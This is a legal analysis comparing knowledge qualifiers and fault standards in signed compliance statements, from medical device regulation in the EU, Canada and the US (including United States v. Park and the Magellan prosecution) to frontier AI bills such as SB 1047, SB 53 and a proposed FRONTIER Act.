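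Whoever signs the declaration does so on the company's behalf, and Article 19 does not specify which officer must sign. Under that article, drawing up the declaration makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance with the Regulation and all other EU law that applies to the device. Every manufacturer must have available an expert, the person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that the declaration exists and stays up to date. Unlike a Qualified Person, this expert does not have to certify each release. Article 19 sets no penalty for the individual who signs.

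A manufacturer based outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it. Under the Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the representative is jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer for defective devices if the manufacturer has not met its obligations. A patient in Lyon injured by a pump could then claim the full loss from the representative instead of pursuing the manufacturer in Taiwan, even though the representative had no part in designing the pump.

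Importers and distributors must check that the declaration exists, but the Regulation does not require them to repeat the tests behind it. Distributors must act with due care and may check a representative sample of the devices they supply. Neither may sell a device that it considers, or has "reason to believe", does not comply. That phrase covers constructive knowledge, so an importer that has received several complaints about overdoses can't keep selling the pump just because the paperwork is in order.

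The manufacturer must also "continuously update" the declaration, whereas British company boards don't have to revise their declarations on controls when new facts emerge. If someone opens the engineer's file six months after launch, the pump company can't defend its declaration as an honest record of what it believed at the time. It also can't add an exception for the battery, because the declaration has to state that the pump meets the requirements. It would presumably have to correct the fault or stop selling the pump.

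### Canada's attestation about evidence

Canada divides medical devices into four classes, with the riskiest in Class IV. An application to license a Class II device must include a senior official's attestation that the manufacturer "has objective evidence to establish that the device meets" the safety and effectiveness requirements in the Government of Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations* (1998).

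The official attests that the company holds the evidence. If nobody tested a pump, the attestation is false even if the pump works perfectly, and a regulator can find this out by asking for the evidence. The minister may request more information or samples while considering an application. After licensing the device, the minister may request samples or an analysis if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the device may not meet the requirements.

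It is less clear whether the attestation can be true of a defective pump. If evidence can "establish" only what is true, the attestation is false whenever the pump is defective, like the EU declaration. But if evidence establishes a conclusion when it would satisfy a competent reviewer, the official could truthfully sign for a pump with a fault that no sensible test had revealed. The second reading is probably better, because the official attests to what the company has, and nobody can hold evidence about a fault that hasn't appeared.

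Neither reading helps much in the pump case. The company has a test result showing that the pump can run at twice the set rate, and it can't establish that the pump is safe by counting only the tests that went well. It doesn't matter that the result never reached the senior official, because her attestation concerns the manufacturer's evidence, not her own knowledge.

A pump that can deliver a double dose may well belong in a higher class, which has different application requirements. For a Class III device, the manufacturer submits a summary of the studies it relies on to show that the device meets the requirements. For Class IV, it must provide a risk assessment and detailed information about those studies. Only the Class II list includes the attestation about objective evidence, so Canada seems to accept an official's attestation for lower-risk devices and to examine the evidence itself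 for higher-risk ones. Even for Class II, the manufacturer must also supply a certificate from an outside registrar covering its quality management system.

The summary required for a Class III device covers studies "on which the manufacturer relies", and a manufacturer does not rely on a test that its product failed. An applicant could therefore list every study the rule covers and omit a failed battery test, although the government could still object that the application was misleading.

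The minister may refuse a licence if the applicant made a false or misleading statement in the application, and may suspend a licence on reasonable grounds to believe that the licensee made such a statement. Neither power depends on what the applicant knew. The minister normally has to give written notice and a chance to respond before suspending a licence, but can suspend it immediately to prevent injury. These measures affect the company's right to sell the device, so the official who signed may face no personal consequences.

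Each year before 1 November, the manufacturer must also confirm that the information and documents it has supplied "are still correct", or describe what has changed. This statement has no knowledge qualifier either, and a manufacturer that fails to provide it may lose its licence.

### "I believe to the best of my knowledge"

In the United States, the company can seek permission to sell the pump through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the relevant section of the statute. The company tries to show that the pump is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, and it can't sell the pump until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees. That decision is not official approval, and a company breaks the law if it suggests otherwise.

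The eCFR's *Information required in a premarket notification submission* requires the notification to include a statement that the submitter believes, to the best of his or her knowledge, that everything in it is truthful and accurate and that no material fact has been omitted. FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement* provides a form in which the signatory gives her position in the company and certifies her belief with the words "I believe to the best of my knowledge".

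This certificate covers the contents of the submission. It can be true even though the pump is dangerous, provided the company reports the battery test. Leaving the test out omits a material fact, even if every figure the company reports is correct. Whether the certificate is then false depends on the signatory's state of mind.

The word "believe" has the same effect here as in the American water-permit certificate. An executive who thinks the submission probably leaves something out can't truthfully sign, even if she has deliberately avoided learning any details.

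The purpose of "to the best of my knowledge" is less clear. The signer's belief can only rest on what she knows or has heard, so the words may be redundant. They may also signal to the FDA that she does not claim to have checked anything. That reading would weaken an argument, like the one in *Omnicare*, that a statement of belief can imply some inquiry behind it. But "the best of" could equally mean that she has considered everything she knows, including conversations she only half remembers. A drafter who wants either meaning would do better to state it explicitly.

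The signatory must be a "responsible person" at the company. The FDA gives a consultant as an example of someone who may not sign. A consultant might write most of the submission but know only what the client chose to provide, like the lawyer whom Pentalpha asked about patents without mentioning that it had copied the fryer. A knowledge qualifier would let such a person truthfully sign almost anything. The rule doesn't guarantee a well-informed signatory, though, because a manager in the company's own regulatory department may never have spoken to the battery engineer.

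The certificate contains no inquiry clause, but the FDA expects companies to investigate some of their data. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), it reminded device companies to evaluate outside testing firms carefully and verify all their results independently before submitting them. One reason is Mid-Link Technology Testing, a Chinese laboratory that, according to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, had copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. An executive might honestly believe such results and sign a true certificate. The FDA will still reject all study data from Mid-Link until the laboratory resolves the problems, so the executive's company may have to pay for the tests again.

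### The Class III certification, clause by clause

Some applicants must sign a second certificate. The FDA puts the highest-risk devices in Class III, which normally requires a more demanding approval process. But a company can use a 510(k) to claim equivalence to certain Class III devices sold before December 1990, if the FDA has not yet issued a final rule requiring premarket approval for them. The company must then summarise the kinds of safety and effectiveness problems associated with that type of device, and certify the search it did to prepare the summary.

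The certificate makes three claims, which appear below in the wording of the regulation that FDA issued.

| Claim | Wording | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Search | "I have conducted a reasonable search of all information known or otherwise available" about reported problems | The signatory made no search, or an inadequate one |
| Awareness | "I am aware of the types of problems" that can affect this type of device | She does not know what the problems are |
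| Completeness | "To the best of my knowledge", the summary of problems is "complete and accurate" | She knows of an error or a gap |

The search claim is an inquiry clause with no knowledge qualifier. "Known or otherwise available" means the signatory must search beyond her own company's files, for example in published studies and other manufacturers' recall notices. But the claim covers only reported problems, and the search has to be reasonable, not exhaustive.

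The signatory certifies that "I" conducted the search, although the underlying rule requires only a certificate that someone conducted one. A chief executive whose safety team spent three weeks reading recall notices could truthfully certify that a search was conducted, but on a strict reading she could not truthfully sign the form. The FDA would probably accept a search that she had supervised, but the American water-permit certificate handles delegation better because its signatory states that staff prepared the document under her direction or supervision.

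The awareness claim has the opposite effect to a knowledge qualifier, because ignorance makes it false. Suppose the executive orders an excellent search but signs without reading the results. The search was reasonable and she knows of no gap in the summary, but she can't truthfully say that she is aware of the problems. No other certificate discussed so far deals as directly with a signatory who delegates the work and ignores the findings.

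Taken literally, the awareness claim may be too broad, because it covers all problems to which the device "is susceptible", including unreported ones. If a pump of that type has an undiscovered fault, nobody can be aware of it, so every signatory's statement is false. A court would probably limit the claim to problems that a reasonable search would reveal.

The signatory claims to have searched and to know what the problems are before she says "to the best of my knowledge", so the qualifier protects her only against problems that a reasonable search would miss. The same words excuse far more ignorance in the truthful-and-accurate statement, where no such claim comes before them.

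The certificate may still not cover the pump company's own battery test. The regulation has a blank for the "type of device", and the search concerns the older Class III device and similar products legally on the market, so a bench result from an unreleased pump arguably falls outside it. The form in FDA's *Premarket Notification Class III Certification and Summary* has a blank for the "device name" instead. If the company enters its new pump's name, its own tests look much more relevant. In either case, leaving out the battery test would be a material omission from the notification as a whole, which the truthful-and-accurate statement covers.

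The FDA uses a knowledge qualifier more precisely in a certificate about commercial secrecy. A company that wants the FDA to keep its plans for a new device confidential certifies that neither it "nor, to the best of his knowledge, anyone else" has revealed them publicly. The qualifier applies only to what outsiders have done, since the signatory can find out about the company's own conduct.

### Penalties for false statements to the FDA

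The secrecy certificate also requires the applicant to acknowledge two laws against giving the government false information, section 1001 of title 18 and section 331(q) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. Section 1001 covers false statements to the federal government generally, and a prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully. Section 331(q) bans submitting a required device report that is "false or misleading in any material respect" and does not mention knowledge.

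In the U.S. Code, section 333 sets the punishment for breaches of section 331. Its basic criminal offence requires no particular state of mind. General federal sentencing law allows higher criminal fines than those shown here.

| What the government must show | Maximum penalty in section 333 |
|---|---|
| A breach of section 331 | One year in prison and a $1,000 fine |
| A breach with intent to defraud or mislead, or after an earlier conviction | Three years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
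| A breach of a requirement relating to devices (civil penalty) | $15,000 per violation, up to $1 million in one proceeding |

For breaches of certain reporting and manufacturing rules, the civil penalty applies only if the breach was significant or knowing, or created a risk to public health. When setting the amount, the FDA must also consider how culpable the person was.

Suppose the pump executive asked all the right questions, found no problems and signed the truthful-and-accurate statement, but the submission left out a dangerous test result. Her certificate is true because she believed the submission was complete. The submission may still have been misleading in a material respect because of the omission, and the knowledge qualifier, which limits only what she certified, does not change that.

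Section 333 also lets some people rely on another company's signature. A hospital supplier that ships a misbranded pump can avoid the basic criminal penalty if it received the pump in good faith and has a guaranty that the pump was not adulterated or misbranded, signed by the person in the United States who provided it. Unlike a knowledge qualifier, which protects the person who signs, the guaranty protects the supplier that receives it.

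### *United States v. Park* and the responsible officer

Prosecutors can charge an executive over the product even if her certificate is true. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* include introducing an adulterated or misbranded device into interstate commerce. Broadly, a device is adulterated if its quality or manufacture falls below legal standards, and misbranded if its labelling is misleading or the company failed to make certain required reports. A pump that does not run at the rate its labelling promises might be misbranded.

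The leading case on executives' liability concerned rodents in a food company's warehouses. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970, the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. The following year, inspectors found rodents at a second warehouse, in Baltimore, and the FDA wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the manager in charge of Baltimore was investigating and would correct the problem. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they found that conditions had improved but that some food was still contaminated by rodents.

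Acme pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court reversed the conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict him without finding that he had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), with Chief Justice Burger writing for the majority.

The majority held that the prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The prosecution did not have to show that he was aware of any wrongdoing, but his title alone was not enough. Officers with that authority have a duty to look for violations and remedy them, and to put measures in place to prevent them.

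An officer can claim in her defence that she was powerless to prevent the violation. If she produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power. The law does not demand what is "objectively impossible". Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates, but he had been warned in the Philadelphia letter that his system was not working. In a footnote, the majority observed that even if nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, a chief executive might be able to deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

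Burger justified this strict standard on the ground that the public can't protect itself from unsafe products. A patient connected to an infusion pump can't test its battery, but the company's officers can have it tested, and they chose jobs that carry that responsibility.

Three justices dissented. Justice Stewart thought a jury should have to find at least negligence. In his view, the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it considered him responsible, which left the jurors to decide what "responsible" meant. The fines were small, but he pointed out that a first conviction could bring a year in prison and a second, three years.

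The disagreement was partly about the instructions to the jury. Stewart read the majority's account of the law as "the language of negligence" and agreed with it. Burger accepted that the offence implies some blame, but also wrote that it demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which sounds stricter than ordinary care. The legislative history modestly supports the majority. In 1948, the Senate voted to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the change.

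The provision in Park's case applied to devices as well as food, so the same reasoning can apply to the pump executive. She had the authority to prevent the sale, and if she never asked the test team about open results, she failed to use it. Prosecutors would be charging her over the pump, not the certificate, so the certificate's opening words, "I believe to the best of my knowledge", would be no defence.

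The executive who asked and found nothing has a better case. She could argue that she was powerless because her diligent questions had not uncovered the misfiled result. A prosecutor might reply that she could have set up a monthly comparison of tests performed with results on file. That argument's success would probably depend on whether other device makers did this and whether she had any warning that results were being misfiled.

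A sincere certificate could still help either executive avoid the heavier penalty. If she honestly believed that the submission was complete, it would be hard to prove that she intended to defraud or mislead anyone.

### The Magellan Diagnostics executives

In a recent American prosecution, the government alleged that executives of Magellan Diagnostics knew about a fault in its LeadCare devices, which measure lead in blood. Some of the devices gave falsely low results when testing blood drawn from a vein instead of a fingertip. A child with lead poisoning could therefore appear healthy and remain exposed to the source of the lead.

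In April 2023, prosecutors charged the former chief executive Amy Winslow, chief operating officer Hossein Maleknia and director of quality and regulatory affairs Reba Daoust. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Amy Winslow, Hossein Maleknia, and Reba Daoust* lists the charges as wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to defraud a federal agency, and introducing misbranded devices with intent to defraud and mislead. MedTech Dive reports that, according to the indictment, the executives first learned of the problem in one model around June 2013, while the FDA was considering whether to clear it.

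All three pleaded guilty to fewer charges in March 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements and FDCA Violations* (2025) gives the outcomes:

| Defendant | Guilty plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Winslow | One felony count of introducing misbranded devices | One year of home detention and a $10,000 fine |
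| Maleknia | Two felony counts of introducing misbranded devices | Nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine |
| Daoust | One felony count of making false statements | One year of probation, including six months of home detention, and a $600 fine |

The company paid far more. *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices* records a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million in compensation for patients.

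Prosecutors did not need the *Park* doctrine to convict people who knew about the fault. Two of the executives admitted felonies over the product itself, and under section 333 a first offence of that kind carries more than a year in prison only if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead. Prosecutors also said that the three had misled customers and the FDA about when they discovered the malfunction. The date of discovery matters as much under a knowledge qualifier, because a certificate that would be false if the signatory learned of the fault the day before signing may be true if she learned of it the day after. A signatory who knew before signing therefore has a reason to lie about the date, and investigators need dated records to detect the lie.

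### Which states of knowledge each form catches

For the first three forms, the table assumes that the battery fault breaches the applicable safety requirements and that the company left the test out of its American submission. The Class III certification covers reported problems with similar devices, so for that column the table assumes instead that hospitals had reported older pumps running too fast after a battery change and that the company left those reports out of its summary.

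| The executive's position | EU declaration | Canadian attestation | US truthful-and-accurate statement | US Class III certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew | False | False | False | False |
| Suspected it and avoided asking | False | False | False if she thought the submission was probably incomplete; otherwise true on the bare words, unless wilful blindness counts as knowledge | False, because she made no reasonable search |
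| Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | False | False | True, unless the law reads in constructive knowledge | False, because she made no reasonable search |
| Could not have found it that way | False | Probably false if the result was in the company's files; arguably true if nobody had run the test | True | True, unless a court reads the awareness claim literally |

The EU declaration is false in every row, but Article 19 places the responsibility on the manufacturer. Of the four statements, only the Class III certification distinguishes an executive who would have found the problem by looking from one who could not have found it. If regulators want to punish individuals for failing to look, that distinction matters more than making the statement false in as many cases as possible.

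In the United States, the executive's personal risk doesn't follow either of the last two columns. Under *Park*, prosecutors could charge the executive who never asked, even though her truthful-and-accurate statement was true. They might also charge the one who asked and found nothing, if they could prove she had the power to prevent the sale of a defective pump.

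## What AI developers are asked to state about frontier models

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required a senior officer of each frontier model developer to sign a statement of compliance covering how the company tests and releases its models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto a setback for oversight. The drafts are still useful because the drafters rewrote the compliance statement in public and explained the main changes.

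Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. Shortly before release, one of its testers finds that a copy of the model will explain how to make a nerve agent after a few hours of extra training. She saves the result in her own project folder. The chief technology officer, who is due to sign the company's certificate, has not heard about it.

As passed by the California Legislature, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers had to describe how their tests dealt with modifications made after training, so they were supposed to look for evidence like the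 tester's result.

### Certifying under penalty of perjury

The early June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have let a developer claim an exemption from most of the bill's duties before training a model. The developer had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, and certify the basis for this claim under penalty of perjury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22 because a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet. The committee removed the exemption, partly for that reason.

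The deleted text contained an unusually concrete version of constructive knowledge. A mistaken claim to the exemption was unreasonable if the mistake came from ignoring a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or certain standard-setting or testing bodies, had identified it by the time of release. This test is easier to apply than asking what a reasonable developer would have known. But it did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could in theory have been responsible for missing a risk that only a competitor knew about.

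A developer without an exemption had to certify every year that it complied with the bill's safety requirements. The certificate had no knowledge qualifier, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it, again under penalty of perjury.

Perjury usually involves a deliberate falsehood, so the penalty would have added a mental element that the certificate lacked, much as section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley does. However, section 125 of California's Penal Code treats a speaker who makes an unqualified statement she does not know to be true as if she knew it to be false. An honest belief that the company complied would probably still have been a defence, but a chief technology officer who signed without any idea whether it complied would have been at greater risk.

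The committee's version also required the certificate to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, which survived into the final bill.

### What "reasonable assurance" meant in the bill

The June version's entire definition of reasonable assurance was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers did not have to be certain, but the definition did not specify how confident they had to be. Auditors, by contrast, describe reasonable assurance as a high level of confidence, which a developer that was 60% confident could not claim to have.

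The phrase "reasonable assurance" was part of the bill's requirements and did not limit what the officer claimed in the certificate. She certified compliance with the bill, which required a safety and security protocol, the developer's written plan for managing risk. Following the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to identify tests that could provide the same assurance about a particular model. In the nerve-agent case, the officer's certificate would have been false if the planned tests were too weak to provide this assurance, even if she sincerely believed in them.

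Opponents often described the standard as much stricter than it was. The bill's definition made clear that no guarantee was required, but according to Brookings, a Washington research institute, a common complaint was that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible", which is probably true of a guarantee.

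### The August amendments

Developers were among those pressing for changes to the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature changed it substantially. In its letter of 23 July, it proposed holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing the rules before any harm occurred, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Others in the industry argued that criminal penalties would deter innovation.

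In August, Wiener amended the bill. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the two versions.

| | Committee version, June 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance |
| Recipient | A proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General |
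| Signatory | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The same |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance of not producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing one |
| Civil penalty when a violation causes no harm | Possible | Only if the violation creates an imminent risk or threat to public safety |

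Calvin preferred "reasonable care" because models can behave in unexpected ways, so nobody can foresee every harm, and because it is already the most common standard in the law on compensation for injuries. Reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

Reasonable assurance and reasonable care can lead to different results when nobody knows how to test for a danger. If the best available tests miss most cases in which extra training makes a model dangerous, no developer can have reasonable assurance, but a developer that runs those tests thoroughly may still have taken reasonable care. One of the final bill's four factors for judging care was how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company could therefore have defended a weak method by showing that its competitors did no better, although this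 factor was not conclusive.

Another factor was the quality and rigor of the developer's investigation of risks. In the nerve-agent case, a court would have asked why the tester's result stayed in her folder and whether anyone had a duty to collect such results before release.

The final bill expressed some duties in terms of care, but it still banned developers from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The officer's statement also covered compliance with this ban, so she would have been vouching for the model itself, without a knowledge qualifier, as well as for her company's conduct. If the model posed an unreasonable risk because of what the tester found, her statement would have been false even if the company had been careful.

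Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own suggestions. The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain.

### What the officer would have signed

The final statement of compliance had to include three things besides the claim of compliance:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable
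- an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them
- a description of how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the testing done to support the statement and the contact details of any outsiders she relied on

SB 1047 would have required an officer to describe her checks, which goes further than most inquiry clauses. A Canadian officer states that she exercised reasonable diligence, and the reader has to take her word for it. Under SB 1047, an officer who had read only a four-page summary from the head of testing would have had to say so. The bill set no minimum for the inquiry, so an accurate description of a poor one would have met the requirement. But the Attorney General could have seen how poor it was and asked the outsiders whether they agreed with her account.

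The second item is also unusual because it required the officer to explain how her own company's plan might fail. If the chief technology officer had asked her testers how the plan might fail, one of them might have mentioned the nerve agent.

The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance. That gave the officer time to check, but her refusal to sign would not have kept a dangerous model off the market, unlike a Qualified Person's refusal, which stops a batch of medicine from being released.

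The bill gave the chief technology officer some help in learning about problems. It required developers to have an internal channel through which employees could anonymously report suspected violations. At least once a quarter, developers had to share each report with officers and directors other than those whose conduct was in question. If the tester had used the channel, the chief technology officer could hardly have claimed later that nobody told her.

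### What a false statement would have cost

The August amendments left very little punishment for a false statement alone. A civil penalty required a violation that had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $20 million and $60 million in the example. For a violation that did neither, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or a declaration, but not this penalty.

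The bill imposed its duties on the developer and set no separate penalty for the officer who signed. Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would still apply, so lying still carried legal risk without the perjury provision. But removing that provision did remove the most obvious personal risk for an officer who signed an unqualified statement without checking it.

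The bill would have required each developer to undergo an annual independent audit from 2026, with the lead auditor signing to certify the results. It expressly banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports, but contained no matching sentence about the officer's statement.

### False statements under SB 53

California's SB 53 of 2025 relies more on disclosure than the state's earlier frontier model bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, while an earlier version of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they could.

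SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it, but it does not require an executive to certify anything. The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban has no knowledge requirement, so whether a company is liable depends mostly on the exception. Suppose the company publishes a report stating that its model gives no meaningful help with chemical weapons, even after further training. If the people responsible for the report knew about the nerve-agent result, they did not act in good faith. If they suspected something and avoided asking, they probably did not act in good faith either. If they suspected nothing but never asked the testers for their results, they acted in good faith, but the statement was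 probably not reasonable. The exception should protect the company only if they made proper inquiries and still missed the result. The fault standard is therefore close to negligence, although the word does not appear.

But it is unclear whose good faith counts. The tester, a company employee, knew the statement was wrong. A court might attribute her knowledge to the company, or it might consider only what the people who wrote and approved the report knew. Having a named signatory would not fully solve this problem, since the company could still be liable for what other employees knew, but it would give investigators one person whose knowledge and inquiries they could examine.

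The EU's AI Act requires a declaration of conformity, like the one for medical devices, for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

### The FRONTIER Act: outsiders sign

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. The bill would require many written statements from developers, but no executive would have to sign them. It would require signatures only from outside auditors and assessors.

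Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report on or before release, describing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results.

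The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risk enough. Its lead partner would sign a certificate stating that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The certificate would have no knowledge qualifier, so it would be false if the report contained a mistake that the partner could not have discovered.

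The partner has to sign again after the developer responds to the report, but this time the verifier gives its "professional judgment" on whether the developer's planned actions are adequate. Like the opinions at issue in *Omnicare*, that judgment could mislead readers if the verifier had done much less work than they would expect.

Much of the certificate's difficulty comes from the report having to judge whether risk mitigation is acceptable. The bill calls it acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A Qualified Person works with approved limits, but a verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a chemical attack. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. The certificate of accuracy may therefore mean little more than that the report's facts are right and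 its reasoning is honest.

### Several fault standards in one bill

The FRONTIER Act does not have a single rule for false statements:

| Document | Who makes the statement | What the bill prohibits or penalises | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Developer | Knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
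| Registration statement with details of ownership and contacts | Large developer | Submitting false information | $10,000 per day |
| Response to the verifier's report, sent to the government | Very large developer | A material misrepresentation or omission | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Assessment report | Verifier | Knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission | Loss of its licence |

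The federal rule on transparency reports adopts SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but the exception matters much less because the federal rule covers only knowing inaccuracy. If the people who wrote the report suspected nothing and never asked the testers, they did not knowingly mislead anyone, and the company would not need the exception. Under SB 53, the company would probably lose the exception's protection for the same carelessness.

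The federal rule is stricter in one respect, because it has no materiality limit. A developer that knowingly gave a slightly wrong figure could breach it even if the error would not matter to any reader. The exception might apply if, for example, the developer had rounded a number to make the report easier to follow.

The tester's result might also fall outside the transparency report. The developer must report the results of each assessment conducted under its safety framework. If the tester was following the framework's test plan, leaving out her result would give a false impression of the assessment. If she ran the test on her own initiative, the developer could argue that it was not part of any assessment. Canadian device applications have a similar weakness, because the manufacturer summarises the studies it relies on.

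The bill does not mention knowledge in its provision on the developer's response to the verifier. That is easier to justify, since the response must include a summary of the verifier's main findings. The developer has the original findings, so it has little excuse for summarizing them incorrectly. The government also receives them directly from the verifier and can compare them with the summary.

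The verifier faces less legal risk because the bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except when its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, the victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection. But it is odd that the partner makes an unqualified claim of accuracy when a careless error in it would usually have no consequence for her personally under the bill.

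### Whether an outsider can replace an executive

An outside signatory is less likely to want the model released whatever the consequences. Under the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. An executive, by contrast, might lose a bonus or her job if she refused to sign.

On the other hand, an outsider may know only what the company has chosen to provide, like the consultants whom the FDA bars from signing its truthful-and-accurate statement. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by giving verifiers access to unredacted documents, systems and staff, and by requiring them to describe any material limit on that access. A verifier could learn about the nerve agent by interviewing the tester, but if no one else at the company knew about the file, the verifier would have to pick her out of perhaps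 hundreds of staff.

If new information shows that a claim in the developer's response is no longer accurate, the bill requires the verifier to report this to the government within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The verifier did not make the original claim, whereas the party that issues an EU device declaration also updates it.

Executives, like anyone else, could still face up to ten years in prison under the FRONTIER Act if they wilfully broke an emergency order, or wilfully directed someone else to break one. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The general federal law on false statements to the government would also apply to executives who knowingly and wilfully lied to officials about a model.

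The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. This would affect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It would probably also stop California from reviving SB 1047's statement of compliance, because developers would have used that statement to disclose to the state how they assessed and managed catastrophic risk.

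### "Low" risk and "cannot rule out"

Developers publish system cards and risk reports about a model's capabilities and dangers. In them, they commonly conclude that a risk is "low" or that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. A law against false statements can apply to these phrases even though developers did not write them as certifications.

The statement "The risk is low" has no knowledge qualifier, but it is hard to prove false unless the developer defines "low". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack might seem low to an engineer and intolerable to other people. If the developer defined low risk as passing a named set of tests, a reader could check the claim. But the claim would then cover only what those tests measure, and the model might be dangerous in other ways.

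"We cannot rule out that the model can help make chemical weapons" is a statement about the developer's evidence. It sounds cautious and can be a good reason to add safeguards before release, but bad news can almost never prove it false. If a tester's finding that the model can help became public, the developer could say that it had never claimed the model was safe. The statement would mislead readers only if its writers already knew that the model could explain how to make a nerve agent, because they would then be presenting a known fact as an open question.

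A signatory who writes "to my knowledge, the model can't help make chemical weapons" encourages readers to think the model is safe, while protecting herself if it isn't. If she writes that she "cannot rule out" the danger, she warns readers about it but doesn't say how thoroughly anyone checked. In both cases, readers need to know which tests the company ran and whether any results were missing.

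### What a stock-market listing would add

If a developer listed its shares in the United States, its chief executive and chief financial officer would have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. These cover the company's periodic reports to investors, not model releases. They would cover a false claim in a system card only if the company repeated it in a periodic report, or if leaving out the truth made that report misleading.

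That could easily happen. Suppose the company tells investors in its annual report that its new model passed all its safety tests and that most of the company's revenue depends on it. The nerve-agent result would probably be material, because it could lead to the model's withdrawal, lawsuits or new restrictions. If nobody had told the two officers about the result, they would be in the same position as the pump company's chief executive, and their statements about controls would put them at greater risk than their statement about the report's accuracy.

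The chief technology officer, whom SB 1047 would have allowed to sign, does not have to sign either certificate. The chief financial officer does, although she may know much less about how the company tests its models. A listed developer might therefore ask the chief technology officer and the head of testing for subcertifications.

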